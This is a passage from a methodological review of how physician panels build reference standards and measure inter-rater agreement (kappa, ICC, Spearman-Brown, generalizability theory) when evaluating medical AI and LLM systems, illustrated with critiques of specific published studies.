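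*Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared five panels of three retina specialists, who all graded the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person, and the other four used an online tool where members took turns reviewing disputed photographs. All four online panels agreed closely with the in-person panel (kappa 0.921 to 0.963). Two of the online panels also worked through a list of specific features and needed fewer rounds to agree. So specialists grading diabetic retinopathy don't have to be in the same place at the same time, which makes discussion much easier to arrange.

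Chest X-rays are harder. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) gave 1,100 of them to two separate panels, with three radiologists from each panel reading every image. The radiologists first answered alone, then exchanged comments online for up to two rounds. The comments were anonymous to limit the influence of senior or outspoken members. The table shows agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the readings are completely unreliable. The first column compares individual radiologists, and the others compare the two panels under different rules. "Any reader" counts a finding as present if at least one of the panel's three readers reported it.

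| Finding | Individuals | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

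No rule for combining judgements is best for every finding, because radiologists disagree for different reasons. A fracture is easy to miss but hard to deny once somebody has pointed it out, so counting every fracture that any reader saw works as well as discussing them. When radiologists disagree about a cloudy area, it is usually about what to call it. In that case, accepting any reader's finding works no better than relying on a single radiologist, and discussion works no better than a vote.

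Discussion sometimes worked as it should, as when two radiologists called a heart normal and the third changed their minds by measuring it. But in another case, the two panels discussed the same possible pneumothorax and reached opposite answers. Even after discussion, agreement between the panels on nodules was only 0.33, so an AI system could look good when scored against one panel's answers and mediocre against the other's.

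### Third readers and thresholds

When physicians give scores instead of diagnoses, two raters often differ by a point or so, and sending every difference to a third person would be wasteful. Teams therefore set a threshold, average the two scores when the gap is below it, and send the rest to a third person.

Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested six LLMs on 30 patient descriptions in both Polish and English. Two physicians scored each of the 360 responses out of 24, and their scores differed on 125. A third, more experienced physician reviewed only 18 of these, in which the first two scores differed by three to eight points. For those 18, the third physician's score replaced the average of the first two.

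The team sent the third physician the 18 responses with the largest gaps between the first two physicians' scores, or 5% of the 360. Because this percentage was fixed, the third physician would have received about the same number however well or badly the first two agreed. With a threshold in points, set before scoring, the number would have depended on how much they disagreed. The third physician's score also replaced the average of the first two, so one person decided the score for the responses that were hardest to judge. Taking the median of the three scores would have used everyone's opinion.

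The main finding probably holds despite these objections. If all 18 disputes had concerned one model in one language, every gap had been eight points, and the third physician had always sided completely with the same rater, that model's average would have moved by 2.4 points. That is less than 2.78 points, the smallest difference among the four models that did significantly better in English than in Polish.

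Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, used a fixed threshold for disagreement. Two general practitioners with more than ten years' experience scored each response independently. If their scores for any item differed by more than 10 points, a colleague with 15 years' experience decided, or all three met to agree on a score. These are two different rules, and a protocol that allows both should state in advance when each applies.

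Allowing two doctors' scores for the same item to differ by ten points is also generous. On diagnosis and treatment, the two best models scored 81.80 and 76.46, a gap of just over five points. With the same doctors scoring every response, the doctors' strictness wouldn't affect the ranking, but it could easily determine whether a model passed a mark of 80.

Averaging ratings can hide a serious safety concern. If one rater gives a treatment plan 5 out of 5 and the other gives it 1 because the dose could kill the patient, the average is 3. Another physician should review any claim of possible serious harm, however close the two ratings are.

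Some teams save effort by using the AI system as one of the first two readers. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, when the system and a human grader in a screening programme agreed on a photograph that the specialists had not reviewed, their grade became the reference answer. Any mistake they shared then counted as correct for both. Specialists could check a random sample of these agreed photographs to estimate how often this happens.

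### When only unanimous cases survive

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, applied one of the strictest rules. The benchmark uses records of real visits to test LLMs acting as general practitioners. An LLM questions a simulated patient, orders tests, and then either diagnoses the patient and prescribes treatment or refers them to a specialist.

Two senior physicians marked each record "pass" or "fail" on several criteria. For patients treated by their general practitioner, the evidence had to be sufficient to confirm the diagnosis, the condition had to be common in primary care, and the diagnosis and treatment had to be right. For patients who were referred, the referral had to be strictly necessary and to the right specialty. A case stayed in only if both physicians passed it on every criterion and both voted to keep it. Their instructions were to discard anything "highly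 controversial". This left 2,428 cases.

Requiring two passes is a good way to catch faulty cases, though it offers less protection if the physicians tend to make the same errors. Fatigue could also weaken it. At two minutes per case, each unpaid volunteer would have spent about 81 hours on the retained cases alone.

The rule also removes good cases. If two physicians each wrongly reject 10% of them independently, 19% are lost, probably not at random. In *Establishing a gold standard for test sets*, three expert mammographers read the same breast X-rays. In 95.1% of cancer cases, at least two agreed on whether to recall the patient and where the abnormality was, but all three agreed in only 55.2%. A test restricted to unanimous cases would have lost almost half of the cancers, presumably including many of the subtle ones that are most important for testing an AI system.

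Excluding cases on which the panel disagreed can make a system look better than it is, and *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* strongly advises against it for this reason. If 700 of 1,000 cases are clear and 300 are contested, a system that is right on 90% of the clear cases and 60% of the contested ones scores 81% overall. Without the contested cases, the same system scores 90%. A human baseline on the same cases would probably rise too.

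The strict rule, however, strengthens Chen and colleagues' main finding. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, yet failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist. Both physicians had judged those referrals strictly necessary, so the missed referrals can't be dismissed as borderline.

The rule is less helpful for the check on the AI judge. The same two physicians scored 200 outputs and agreed very closely with the judge on diagnosis (average kappa 0.92). But they were comparing the outputs with reference diagnoses that both had already accepted. Agreement might well have been lower on the contested cases that the rule removed.

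A team can reasonably drop a case when its record is flawed, for instance because the decisive test result is missing. If the record is complete and the physicians still disagree, their disagreement is evidence that the clinical question itself is uncertain. The team should report how many cases it dropped for each reason, ideally with the system's score on the contested ones.

### What the guidance says

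*The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed reporting standard for expert panels so far. Three of its 20 items cover how panels merge judgements. Researchers should report whether the experts first judged alone, how well those first judgements agreed (or why agreement couldn't be calculated), and how the panel resolved disagreements, including any problems such as unequal power among its members. When the team applied the guideline to 30 published studies, the studies omitted a third of the items on average, and most did not report agreement between raters.

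One person rated all 30 studies, and a second rated six of them as a check. After the two discussed their differences, 19% of the first person's ratings on those six changed. That much change is fairly typical for a single careful reader, and is a good reason to have a second. The other 24 studies had no such check.

The guideline came out of a Delphi process, which also shows the method's limits. The team invited 131 people to rate the draft items from 1 to 7, and an item needed a median of at least 6. Only 27 people completed the first round and 20 the second. Every item passed in both rounds. The draft may have been good, but people who liked the idea were probably also more likely to reply. An item can also reach a median of 6 when a sizeable minority would have left it out.

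Delphi works better for writing rules than for settling individual cases, since few physicians would answer hundreds of cases three times. For the general-practice benchmark by Li and colleagues, ten experts in general medicine and two in medical informatics went through three Delphi rounds to agree on which skills the test should cover and how much each should count.

LEADING lists what authors should report but, by design, doesn't specify which rule to use or how many experts to recruit. *Evaluating the performance of a video expert panel in assessing respiratory rate* states that there is still no established guidance on how best to form and use such a panel. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (2026), a review of how researchers change the standard they judge tests against, also calls for formal guidance.

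### One answer or the whole spread?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to merge the judgements into one answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that a majority vote suppresses disagreement. The paper favours soft labels, which record how much support each possible answer received.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that experts can score well only where the reference answer is fairly certain. If 60% of competent doctors would choose one treatment and 40% another, a randomly chosen doctor has a 60% chance of matching a key that accepts only the first, however skilled she is. If doctors split evenly between two options, her chance is no better than a guesser's. A test full of such cases can't distinguish a good system from a poor one, so an AI system that "matches physicians" on it may have achieved little.

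One argument for a single answer key is that a patient usually gets one treatment, and a hospital choosing between two systems wants to know which is right more often. Another is that some disagreement is simply error. The ophthalmologists who missed microaneurysms were wrong, and a key that gave partial credit for their answer would reward the same mistake in an AI system.

Small panels also give a poor measure of how divided the profession is. If doctors were evenly split between two options, three chosen at random would still all agree a quarter of the time. If 80% of doctors favoured one option, a panel of three would split 48% of the time. A three-doctor vote, whether split or unanimous, is therefore weak evidence of whether a case is controversial.

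A simple soft-label scheme gives each answer credit equal to its share of the votes. A model still scores highest under this scheme by always giving the most popular answer. The main effect is that contested cases count for less. On a 60–40 split, the less popular answer scores 20 points out of 100 below the more popular one, whereas with a single majority label it would score 100 points below.

A single answer key is usually the practical choice for a headline score, with a second answer accepted where discussion shows that both are sound. The team should also publish the individual judgements and report the score separately for cases on which the physicians initially agreed and cases on which they didn't. Recording how sure each physician was would help too, though only about 5% of the 318 reviewed studies did so.

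Physicians sometimes need more facts, rather than more opinions, to resolve a disagreement. *Symptom checkers*, a review of evidence on programs that assess people's symptoms, recommends that a panel of clinicians set the diagnosis after a follow-up period, when it can see how the illness developed. Following patients up is expensive, but it may settle questions that discussion alone might not.

Recording each physician's answers separately takes little effort, and later studies may need them. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare AI models with individual dermatologists, using a public collection of skin photographs. In 318 cases, three dermatologists had all judged the photographs good enough to grade. But the public data didn't clearly separate their lists of diagnoses, so the team had to reconstruct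 each dermatologist's list, and could do so reliably for only 78 cases. Those 78 were more contested than the 240 it had to leave out, with more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists. A separate column for each physician in the original file would have avoided the problem.

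## Measuring how far the physicians agree

When physicians record their judgements separately, a team can measure how often the judgements match. The result depends on the physicians, but also on the statistic, the number of raters and the mix of answers, so the same panel's agreement can look excellent or poor.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same judgement. It is easy to understand, but chance alone can make it high when one judgement is much more common than the other. Two physicians who each called a random 90% of answers correct would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them.

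Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kappa divides the raters' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below that level.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, ten physicians judged whether five LLMs had answered 200 exam-style questions correctly. Average agreement between pairs of physicians was 80.1% to 89.1%, depending on the model, but kappa was only 0.555 to 0.656. The gap between the two measures was widest for the two weakest models, whose answers the physicians marked correct only 13.6% and 16.6% of the time. Two physicians who mark nearly every answer incorrect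 will often agree by chance, even if they disagree about which few are correct.

Even these kappas may be somewhat too high. The physicians saw the question bank's own answer next to the models' answers, which probably made their judgements more alike. The team also left out any pair of judgements in which one physician had abstained. Across the whole benchmark, the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, so hard questions counted for less in the kappas.

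When physicians give scores, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close. The usual version makes the penalty proportional to the square of the gap, so it penalizes a four-point gap 16 times as heavily as a one-point gap.

The choice of statistic can change how much raters appear to agree. In *MedTutor* (2026), three radiologists rated how appropriate an AI system's keywords were. They gave exactly the same score 41% of the time and were within one point of each other 80% of the time. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.627, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle several raters and missing scores, was 0.335. An unweighted kappa can't exceed percent agreement, so the 0.627 is almost certainly weighted.

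Agreement in larger panels also needs to be compared with chance. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, asked four medical experts to choose the better of two summaries or call a tie. At least three experts agreed on 54% of the pairs, compared with the third expected if all four had chosen at random among the three options. Kappas between individual experts ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, but each was calculated from only about 50 pairs of summaries, so chance explains some of that spread.

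### One rater or the average of several

For scores from several raters, the usual statistic is the ICC. In its simplest form it is a ratio of variances:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from the raters + everything else)

Some versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measure "absolute agreement", which is lower when some raters are stricter than others. Differences in strictness don't affect the versions that measure "consistency", so a physician who always scores one point lower than her colleagues doesn't reduce the ICC.

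The ICC for a single rater is usually close to the average weighted kappa with squared penalties. *Clinical Validation of Medical-based Large Language Model Chatbots on Ophthalmic Patient Queries* (2026) gives both statistics for 20 sets of ratings. They were 0.395 and 0.393 for the safety of one model's answers, and they differed by at most 0.06 in any set.

An ICC can describe one rater or the average of several, and this makes a much bigger difference. Averages are more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier for Zhang's 30 raters, gives the ICC of the average of *k* raters as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the ICC of one rater. Reaching 0.8, a common target for the average, takes *k* = 4(1 − *r*) / *r* raters.

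The formula works well on real ratings. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes specialists rated 288 answers to patients' questions about their glucose readings. A chatbot had written half of the answers, and the specialists had written the rest. Three specialists scored each answer without knowing who had written it, and none scored their own. The study reports ICCs for one rater and for the average of three, and the formula predicts every three-rater ICC to within 0.001. The last column below applies the formula to a target ICC of 0.8.

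| Quality rated | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |
| Overall quality | 0.272 | 0.529 | 11 |
| Adherence to guidelines | 0.102 | 0.254 | 36 |
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |

Surprisingly, the specialists agreed more about empathy than about clinical accuracy. This may be partly because the chatbot's lead was larger on empathy (1.06 points) than on accuracy (0.56 points).

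That lead also inflates the overall ICC. The single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.154 for the chatbot's answers alone and 0.045 for the clinicians' answers alone. The raters mostly preferred the chatbot, and pooling the two groups of answers counts this shared preference as agreement, although the raters hardly agreed on which clinicians' answers were better. A team that wants to know which of a system's answers are bad should therefore calculate the ICC on that system's answers only.

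A panel with a low ICC can still detect an average difference between two systems, even if it can't reliably identify which individual answers were good. With 144 answers from each source, much of the noise in individual ratings averages out, and the chatbot's lead in overall quality was 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87). This result doesn't show whether other physicians would have preferred the chatbot.

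Some studies report only the ICC for the panel's average score, which is higher than the ICC for a single expert. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) calls the scoring by its five experts "highly reliable", with ICCs from 0.748 to 0.940 for the average of all five. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single expert would have an ICC of about 0.76 on the Western diagnosis, which is still good, but only 0.37 on the instructions for taking the medicine. A panel of two using the same rubric should expect about 0.54 on those instructions.

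### Seven raters for a yes-or-no question

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests LLMs on conversations about health. To check its scoring, physicians read LLM answers and marked whether each one met a given criterion, such as one on emergency referrals or seeking missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 items, each consisting of one conversation, one answer and one criterion. Of these items, 94.1% received judgements from exactly two physicians. The physicians considered the criterion met in 77.0% of their judgements and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the items.

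These figures are enough for a rough kappa. Observed agreement is 0.775. Chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646, assuming that all physicians are equally strict. So

*κ* = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

This slightly understates agreement because a few items had more than two physicians, and a larger group is more likely to split. Counting pairs of physicians instead gives 22.0% disagreement and a kappa of 0.38.

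For yes-or-no judgements, kappa is nearly the same as the ICC of one rater, so it can go into the Spearman–Brown formula. Two physicians would reach a reliability of about 0.53, three about 0.63, and seven about 0.8. A dependable verdict on one item requires about seven physicians, but a total score averaged over thousands of items needs far fewer per item.

A kappa of 0.36 isn't unusual in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa for major depression was 0.28 despite structured criteria. They also cite an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in MedHELM, another evaluation of medical LLMs.

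#### What predicts a split

The most obvious explanations account for very little of the disagreement. Differences in how harshly physicians judge explain only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the share of disputed items by just 0.06 percentage points. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians working within their own specialty agreed no more often, but this was a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the items that physician had judged.

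Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 items, a separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Items | Physicians split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2 |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4 |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0 |

Another set of labels gives a similar result. Physicians disagreed more often on items whose conversation lacked enough context (35.3%) than on items whose conversation had enough (25.8%).

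It makes sense for someone running a panel to fill in missing details in the cases before paying for more raters. This won't remove all the disagreement, because the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in it. The comparison also doesn't seem to adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying, and some criteria may be harder to judge than others.

The 13.4% disagreement rate for medical ambiguity doesn't show that physicians agree on treatment when the medicine itself is ambiguous. Averaged over the three groups, physicians split on 19.2% of items, which is exactly the rate for HealthBench's theme on hedging. The labels therefore probably cover only that theme, where physicians judge how well an answer handles uncertainty. Two doctors can agree that an answer admits the evidence is unclear and still disagree about what they would prescribe.

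#### The 81.8% that isn't all disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas also split up the variation in the physicians' yes-or-no judgements. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of it and the physician for 2.4%. They describe the residual 81.8% as case-level noise and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

Their model has no term for the item itself. Suppose one answer clearly meets a criterion, another clearly fails it, and both physicians say so. The physicians agree perfectly, but the model puts the difference between the two answers in the residual, along with real disagreement.

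The kappa of 0.36 implies that roughly 36% of the variation is common to two physicians judging the same item. The criterion explains about 16 points of that, which leaves about 20 for real differences between answers. The published 81.8% therefore includes roughly 20 points of differences on which the physicians agreed and about 61 points of disagreement or inconsistency. Disagreement is still the largest part, but the published figure overstates it by about a third. Because at least two physicians judged every item, adding an item effect to the model would give a proper estimate.

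Part of the kappa comes from physicians agreeing that some criteria are easy to meet and others difficult. With the criterion held fixed, the reliability of one physician falls to about 0.25. By the same calculation, a panel would then need about 12 physicians to reach 0.8.

MedHELM's 0.43 measures agreement and should be compared with the 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also compare it with their own 2.4%, but that figure measures how much physicians differ in strictness, so a lower value is better.

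### When the important answers are rare

Safety ratings are a particularly bad fit for percent agreement, because most answers are safe. Suppose two physicians each read 100 answers:

| | Physician B: safe | Physician B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician A: safe** | 92 | 3 |
| **Physician A: unsafe** | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 93 of the 100 answers. Physician A calls 95% of answers safe and physician B 96%, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.914, and

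*κ* = (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) ≈ 0.19

The low kappa is the better description here because the physicians flagged eight answers as unsafe between them but agreed on only one. Readers would not learn this from a paper that reported "93% agreement on safety".

Some researchers think kappa understates agreement when one category is rare, so they use a prevalence-adjusted version, 2*p*ₒ − 1, which gives 0.86 in this example. But this is only percent agreement on a different scale, so it hides the same problem.

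With so few unsafe answers, a single answer can also change kappa substantially. If the physicians had jointly flagged one more answer and jointly passed one fewer, percent agreement would still be 93%, but kappa would rise from 0.19 to 0.33. Any kappa for a rare event therefore needs a confidence interval.

It helps to calculate agreement for each category separately. For the unsafe answers, this is twice the number of joint flags divided by all flags, or 2 × 1 / (5 + 4) = 22%. For the safe answers, it is 96%. The average of the two, 59%, is the macro F1 score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, used macro F1 to compare two independent groups of physicians on 82,500 yes-or-no decisions, because this score gives rare and common judgements equal weight.

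Macro F1 can be mistaken for percent agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas write that HealthBench's physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. But they also count the physicians as disagreeing on 19% to 30% of items across the seven themes, so the physicians agreed on 70% to 81%. The 55% to 75% range is probably macro F1, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians.

The most useful thing a team can publish about safety ratings is the table of counts, together with the disputed answers. Readers can calculate any statistic they want from the counts, and see from the answers whether the physicians disagreed about a fatal dose or a missing disclaimer.

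### Reading published figures

#### An ICC close to zero

In *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs*, Vu-Han, Regényi and colleagues (2026) had six spine surgeons score 20 chatbot answers from 1 (excellent) to 4 (unsatisfactory). The single-rater ICC was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so one surgeon's score barely helped predict another's. Even the average of all six surgeons' scores would have an ICC of 0.20.

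Vu-Han and colleagues suggest that the rubric may have left too much room for interpretation, particularly as the surgeons had no calibration session, or that surgeons may really differ about what counts as an adequate explanation for a patient. A third possibility is that the answers were too similar to produce a high ICC, as with the diagnosis ratings in Zhang's study. The surgeons' median scores ranged only from 2 to 3. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found the same effect outside medicine, when two LLMs scored messages in a discussion. They often gave identical scores on some qualities, but the ICC was low because most messages got the same score.

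The ICC alone can't distinguish these explanations. Percent agreement and a count of how often each surgeon used each score would help. If nearly all the scores were 2s and 3s, the surgeons might mostly have been disagreeing over small differences, whereas a mixture of 1s and 4s for the same answer would be a serious dispute. Vu-Han and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0, but they rightly warn that ratings this unreliable can't show that the two are equally good.

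#### An average presented as consensus

In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four physicians to rate health summaries that an LLM had written from smartwatch data. They report ICCs for the average of the four physicians' ratings. The last column gives the equivalent ICCs for a single physician, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

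| Quality rated | Average of four | One physician |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.653 | 0.32 |
| Use of context | 0.478 | 0.19 |
| Harm | 0.416 | 0.15 |
| Personalisation | 0.387 | 0.14 |
| Justifiability | −0.088 | −0.02 |

Narayanswamy and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings of relevance as a "moderate and solid consensus", but a single-rater value of 0.32 hardly supports the idea that the doctors agreed with one another. The value for harm, where agreement matters most, was only 0.15.

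The paper attributes the negative ICC for justifiability to physicians having their own strict thresholds. But the version of the ICC it uses ignores constant differences in strictness, so a physician who always demanded more wouldn't have lowered it. A simpler explanation is that the four physicians showed no detectable agreement about which summaries were better justified.

As in the diabetes study, this doesn't overturn the main result, which is that summaries written with the help of the team's new prediction model scored significantly higher on all five qualities than summaries written without it. The ratings are much weaker evidence about whether any particular summary was harmful.

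#### Kappas that cannot exist

In *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction*, Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues (2026) had eight plastic surgeons compare how ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answered 40 patient questions. They report a kappa of 0.963 for accuracy and call the agreement excellent. They interpret agreement as weak on three other judgments: which answer was easiest to understand (kappa −73.428), which one belonged in a patient brochure (−22.342), and which was least helpful or potentially problematic (−6.125).

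Kappa can't be lower than −1, so something went wrong in the calculation. Cohen's kappa also compares only two raters at a time, and the paper doesn't explain how the team applied it to eight.

The published means and standard deviations suggest that the ICCs were calculated with the three chatbots in place of the raters. On the brochure question, the surgeons chose one chatbot each time, so the three chatbots' shares add up to about 1 for every question. That leaves almost no variation between questions, which makes the ICC very negative, because an ICC for an average, unlike kappa, has no lower limit. Assuming the shares add up to exactly 1, the published figures give an ICC of about −26 for the brochure question, compared with −22.342 in the paper. For the question about the lowest reading level, they give −0.20, compared with −0.199 in the paper.

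That match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If this explanation is right, the 0.963 for accuracy means only that the three chatbots tended to do well and badly on the same questions, and the study has no measure of agreement between surgeons. The impossible number in the table is also a good reason to distrust the plausible ones next to it.

Verbal labels can also mislead. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation* calls an ICC of 0.272 "fair", while a kappa of 0.28 counted as "questionable" in the psychiatric field trials. The number is more informative if the report gives the exact statistic, the number of raters behind it, its confidence interval and whether the physicians had already discussed the answers.

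### Agreement is not correctness

Disagreement between two physicians limits their average accuracy. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. The average accuracy of a pair who disagree on 22.5% of questions therefore can't be higher than 88.75%.

Agreement between physicians does not guarantee that they are right. Physicians can share errors, so even a pair with a kappa near 1 could be wrong on every question on which they agree.

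Laypeople can agree with one another about as much as clinicians do. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), both groups rated LLM answers to medical cases, and the ICC for average scores was 0.49 for the clinicians and 0.50 for the laypeople. The similar figures don't make the groups interchangeable, because they rated partly different qualities, such as medical accuracy for the clinicians and ease of understanding for the laypeople. Neither figure is evidence that the raters could recognise correct medicine. For the clinicians, that evidence may come from their training or from comparing their ratings with what later happened to the patients.

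### Does each physician agree with herself?

Two physicians can also disagree because one or both would answer differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding between normal tissue and cancer, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 59%).

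No physician in HealthBench judged the same item twice, so its data can't separate inconsistency from differences of opinion. Doctors do hold different views, so inconsistency is surely not the only cause of disagreement, but in principle it could produce almost exactly the observed rate by itself. If all the physicians held the same view of every item but each made a random slip in 13% of judgements, two of them would disagree on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 22.6% of items. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency might make up 20–40% of their residual, but this is a guess based on the pathology study.

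The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. If physicians are merely inconsistent, averaging more judgements and shortening sessions will help. If they hold different views, more judgements will only measure the split more precisely, so the team has to clarify the criterion or accept that there are two defensible answers.

To measure how consistent a physician's answers are, a team has to show her the same cases again. It can mix about 30 earlier cases into a session a few weeks later, in a new order and without marking them as repeats, and then calculate percent agreement and kappa between each physician's first and second answers. Ordinary cases work best, because a physician may remember a striking one and repeat her earlier answer.

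Thirty repeats give only a rough estimate of self-agreement. A physician who matches her earlier answer on 24 of them has a self-agreement of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. The estimate can still expose a serious problem, and it makes a panel of two much easier to interpret. If two physicians agree with each other 78% of the time and each agrees with herself 80% of the time, they probably hold much the same views and apply them unevenly. If each agrees with herself 95% of the time instead, the same 78% reflects a real difference in their views.

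## How much two or three physicians can establish

Agreement statistics describe one panel's judgements of one set of cases. Readers usually want to know how the system would do on other cases, judged by other physicians, on a new run. A study samples cases, physicians and runs, and a large sample of one doesn't make up for too small a sample of another.

Generalizability theory is a standard way of working this out. It splits the variation in scores by source, then calculates how much each source adds to the error of the average. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the method for LLMs that grade language learners' answers, and Borgohain and Mariathas followed it in their analysis of HealthBench. If *k* physicians all rate the same *n* answers, one per case, the simplest version is

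standard error² = *C*² / *n* + *P*² / *k* + *E*² / (*nk*)

The standard error is the typical distance between this study's average and the average that unlimited cases and physicians would give. *C* measures how much scores vary from case to case, *P* measures how much the physicians differ in strictness, and *E* measures all other variation. Adding cases shrinks the *C* and *E* terms but not the *P* term.

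Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, *C* and *E* are both 20, and *P* is 6.

| Design | Readings | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, 2 physicians | 100 | 5.5 |
| 500 cases, 2 physicians | 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 50 cases, 20 physicians | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 500 cases divided among 20 physicians | 500 | 1.8 |

Giving the two physicians ten times as many cases barely reduces their standard error, which can't fall below 4.2 however many they read. In the last design, each physician reads a different set of 25 cases. This gives the most precise average with half the work of the two designs above it, but the team would need some cases read by more than one physician to measure agreement.

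When the same physicians score two systems, how strictly each physician grades doesn't affect the comparison, but differences in the kinds of answers they prefer still do. Only a larger panel can show which preference is more common.

Significance tests often ignore that the same few people rated everything. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated the consequences with real ratings. They compared an ideal system with a slightly worse one, using safety ratings from 123 people who had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. For a set of social media comments, keeping the same raters increased the number of ratings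 needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

The raters were laypeople judging safety and toxicity, so the effect may be larger or smaller for physicians. One rating per comment was enough, but each batch of 20 comments had its own raters, so 2,500 ratings could come from more than a hundred people, which is very different from one person rating all 2,500 comments.

### Cases

If a panel reads 50 answers, each to a different case, and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5.8%. A system with that rate would get through 50 cases without a serious error 5% of the time. This 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of answers, so it falls to 1.0% with no serious error in 300 answers. A third physician reading the same 50 answers might catch something the others overlooked, but can't bring the bound below 5.8%.

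The calculation assumes the cases are a random sample of those the system will handle, but they rarely are. *ClinConsensus* had experts grade three models' answers and discarded the cases with combined scores above 50%. The 11 systems it then tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, these scores can't show how often the systems would fall short in ordinary use.

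Good cases also take a lot of physician time. Writing a ClinConsensus case with its 30 criteria took 8 to 16 physician-hours, and checking it took another 2 to 4. At that rate, going from 50 cases to 300 would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours. Most small teams will have to use existing records or published cases instead.

Comparisons between systems are easier because both can answer the same cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. Suppose that on 50 shared cases, system A alone is right on eight and system B alone on two. A leads by 12 percentage points, but if the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time (*p* = 0.11). With the same proportions on 100 cases, A alone would be right on 16 and B alone on four, and *p* would be 0.01.

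### Physicians

Suppose two physicians take the test and score 70% and 78%. Their mean is 74%, and a 95% confidence interval for the mean of physicians in general extends about 51 points either way, from 23% to 125%. We can learn almost nothing about other physicians from these two scores alone. The interval is this wide because two scores give a very poor estimate of how much physicians vary. The table shows how quickly it narrows as more physicians take the test, if the spread stays the same.

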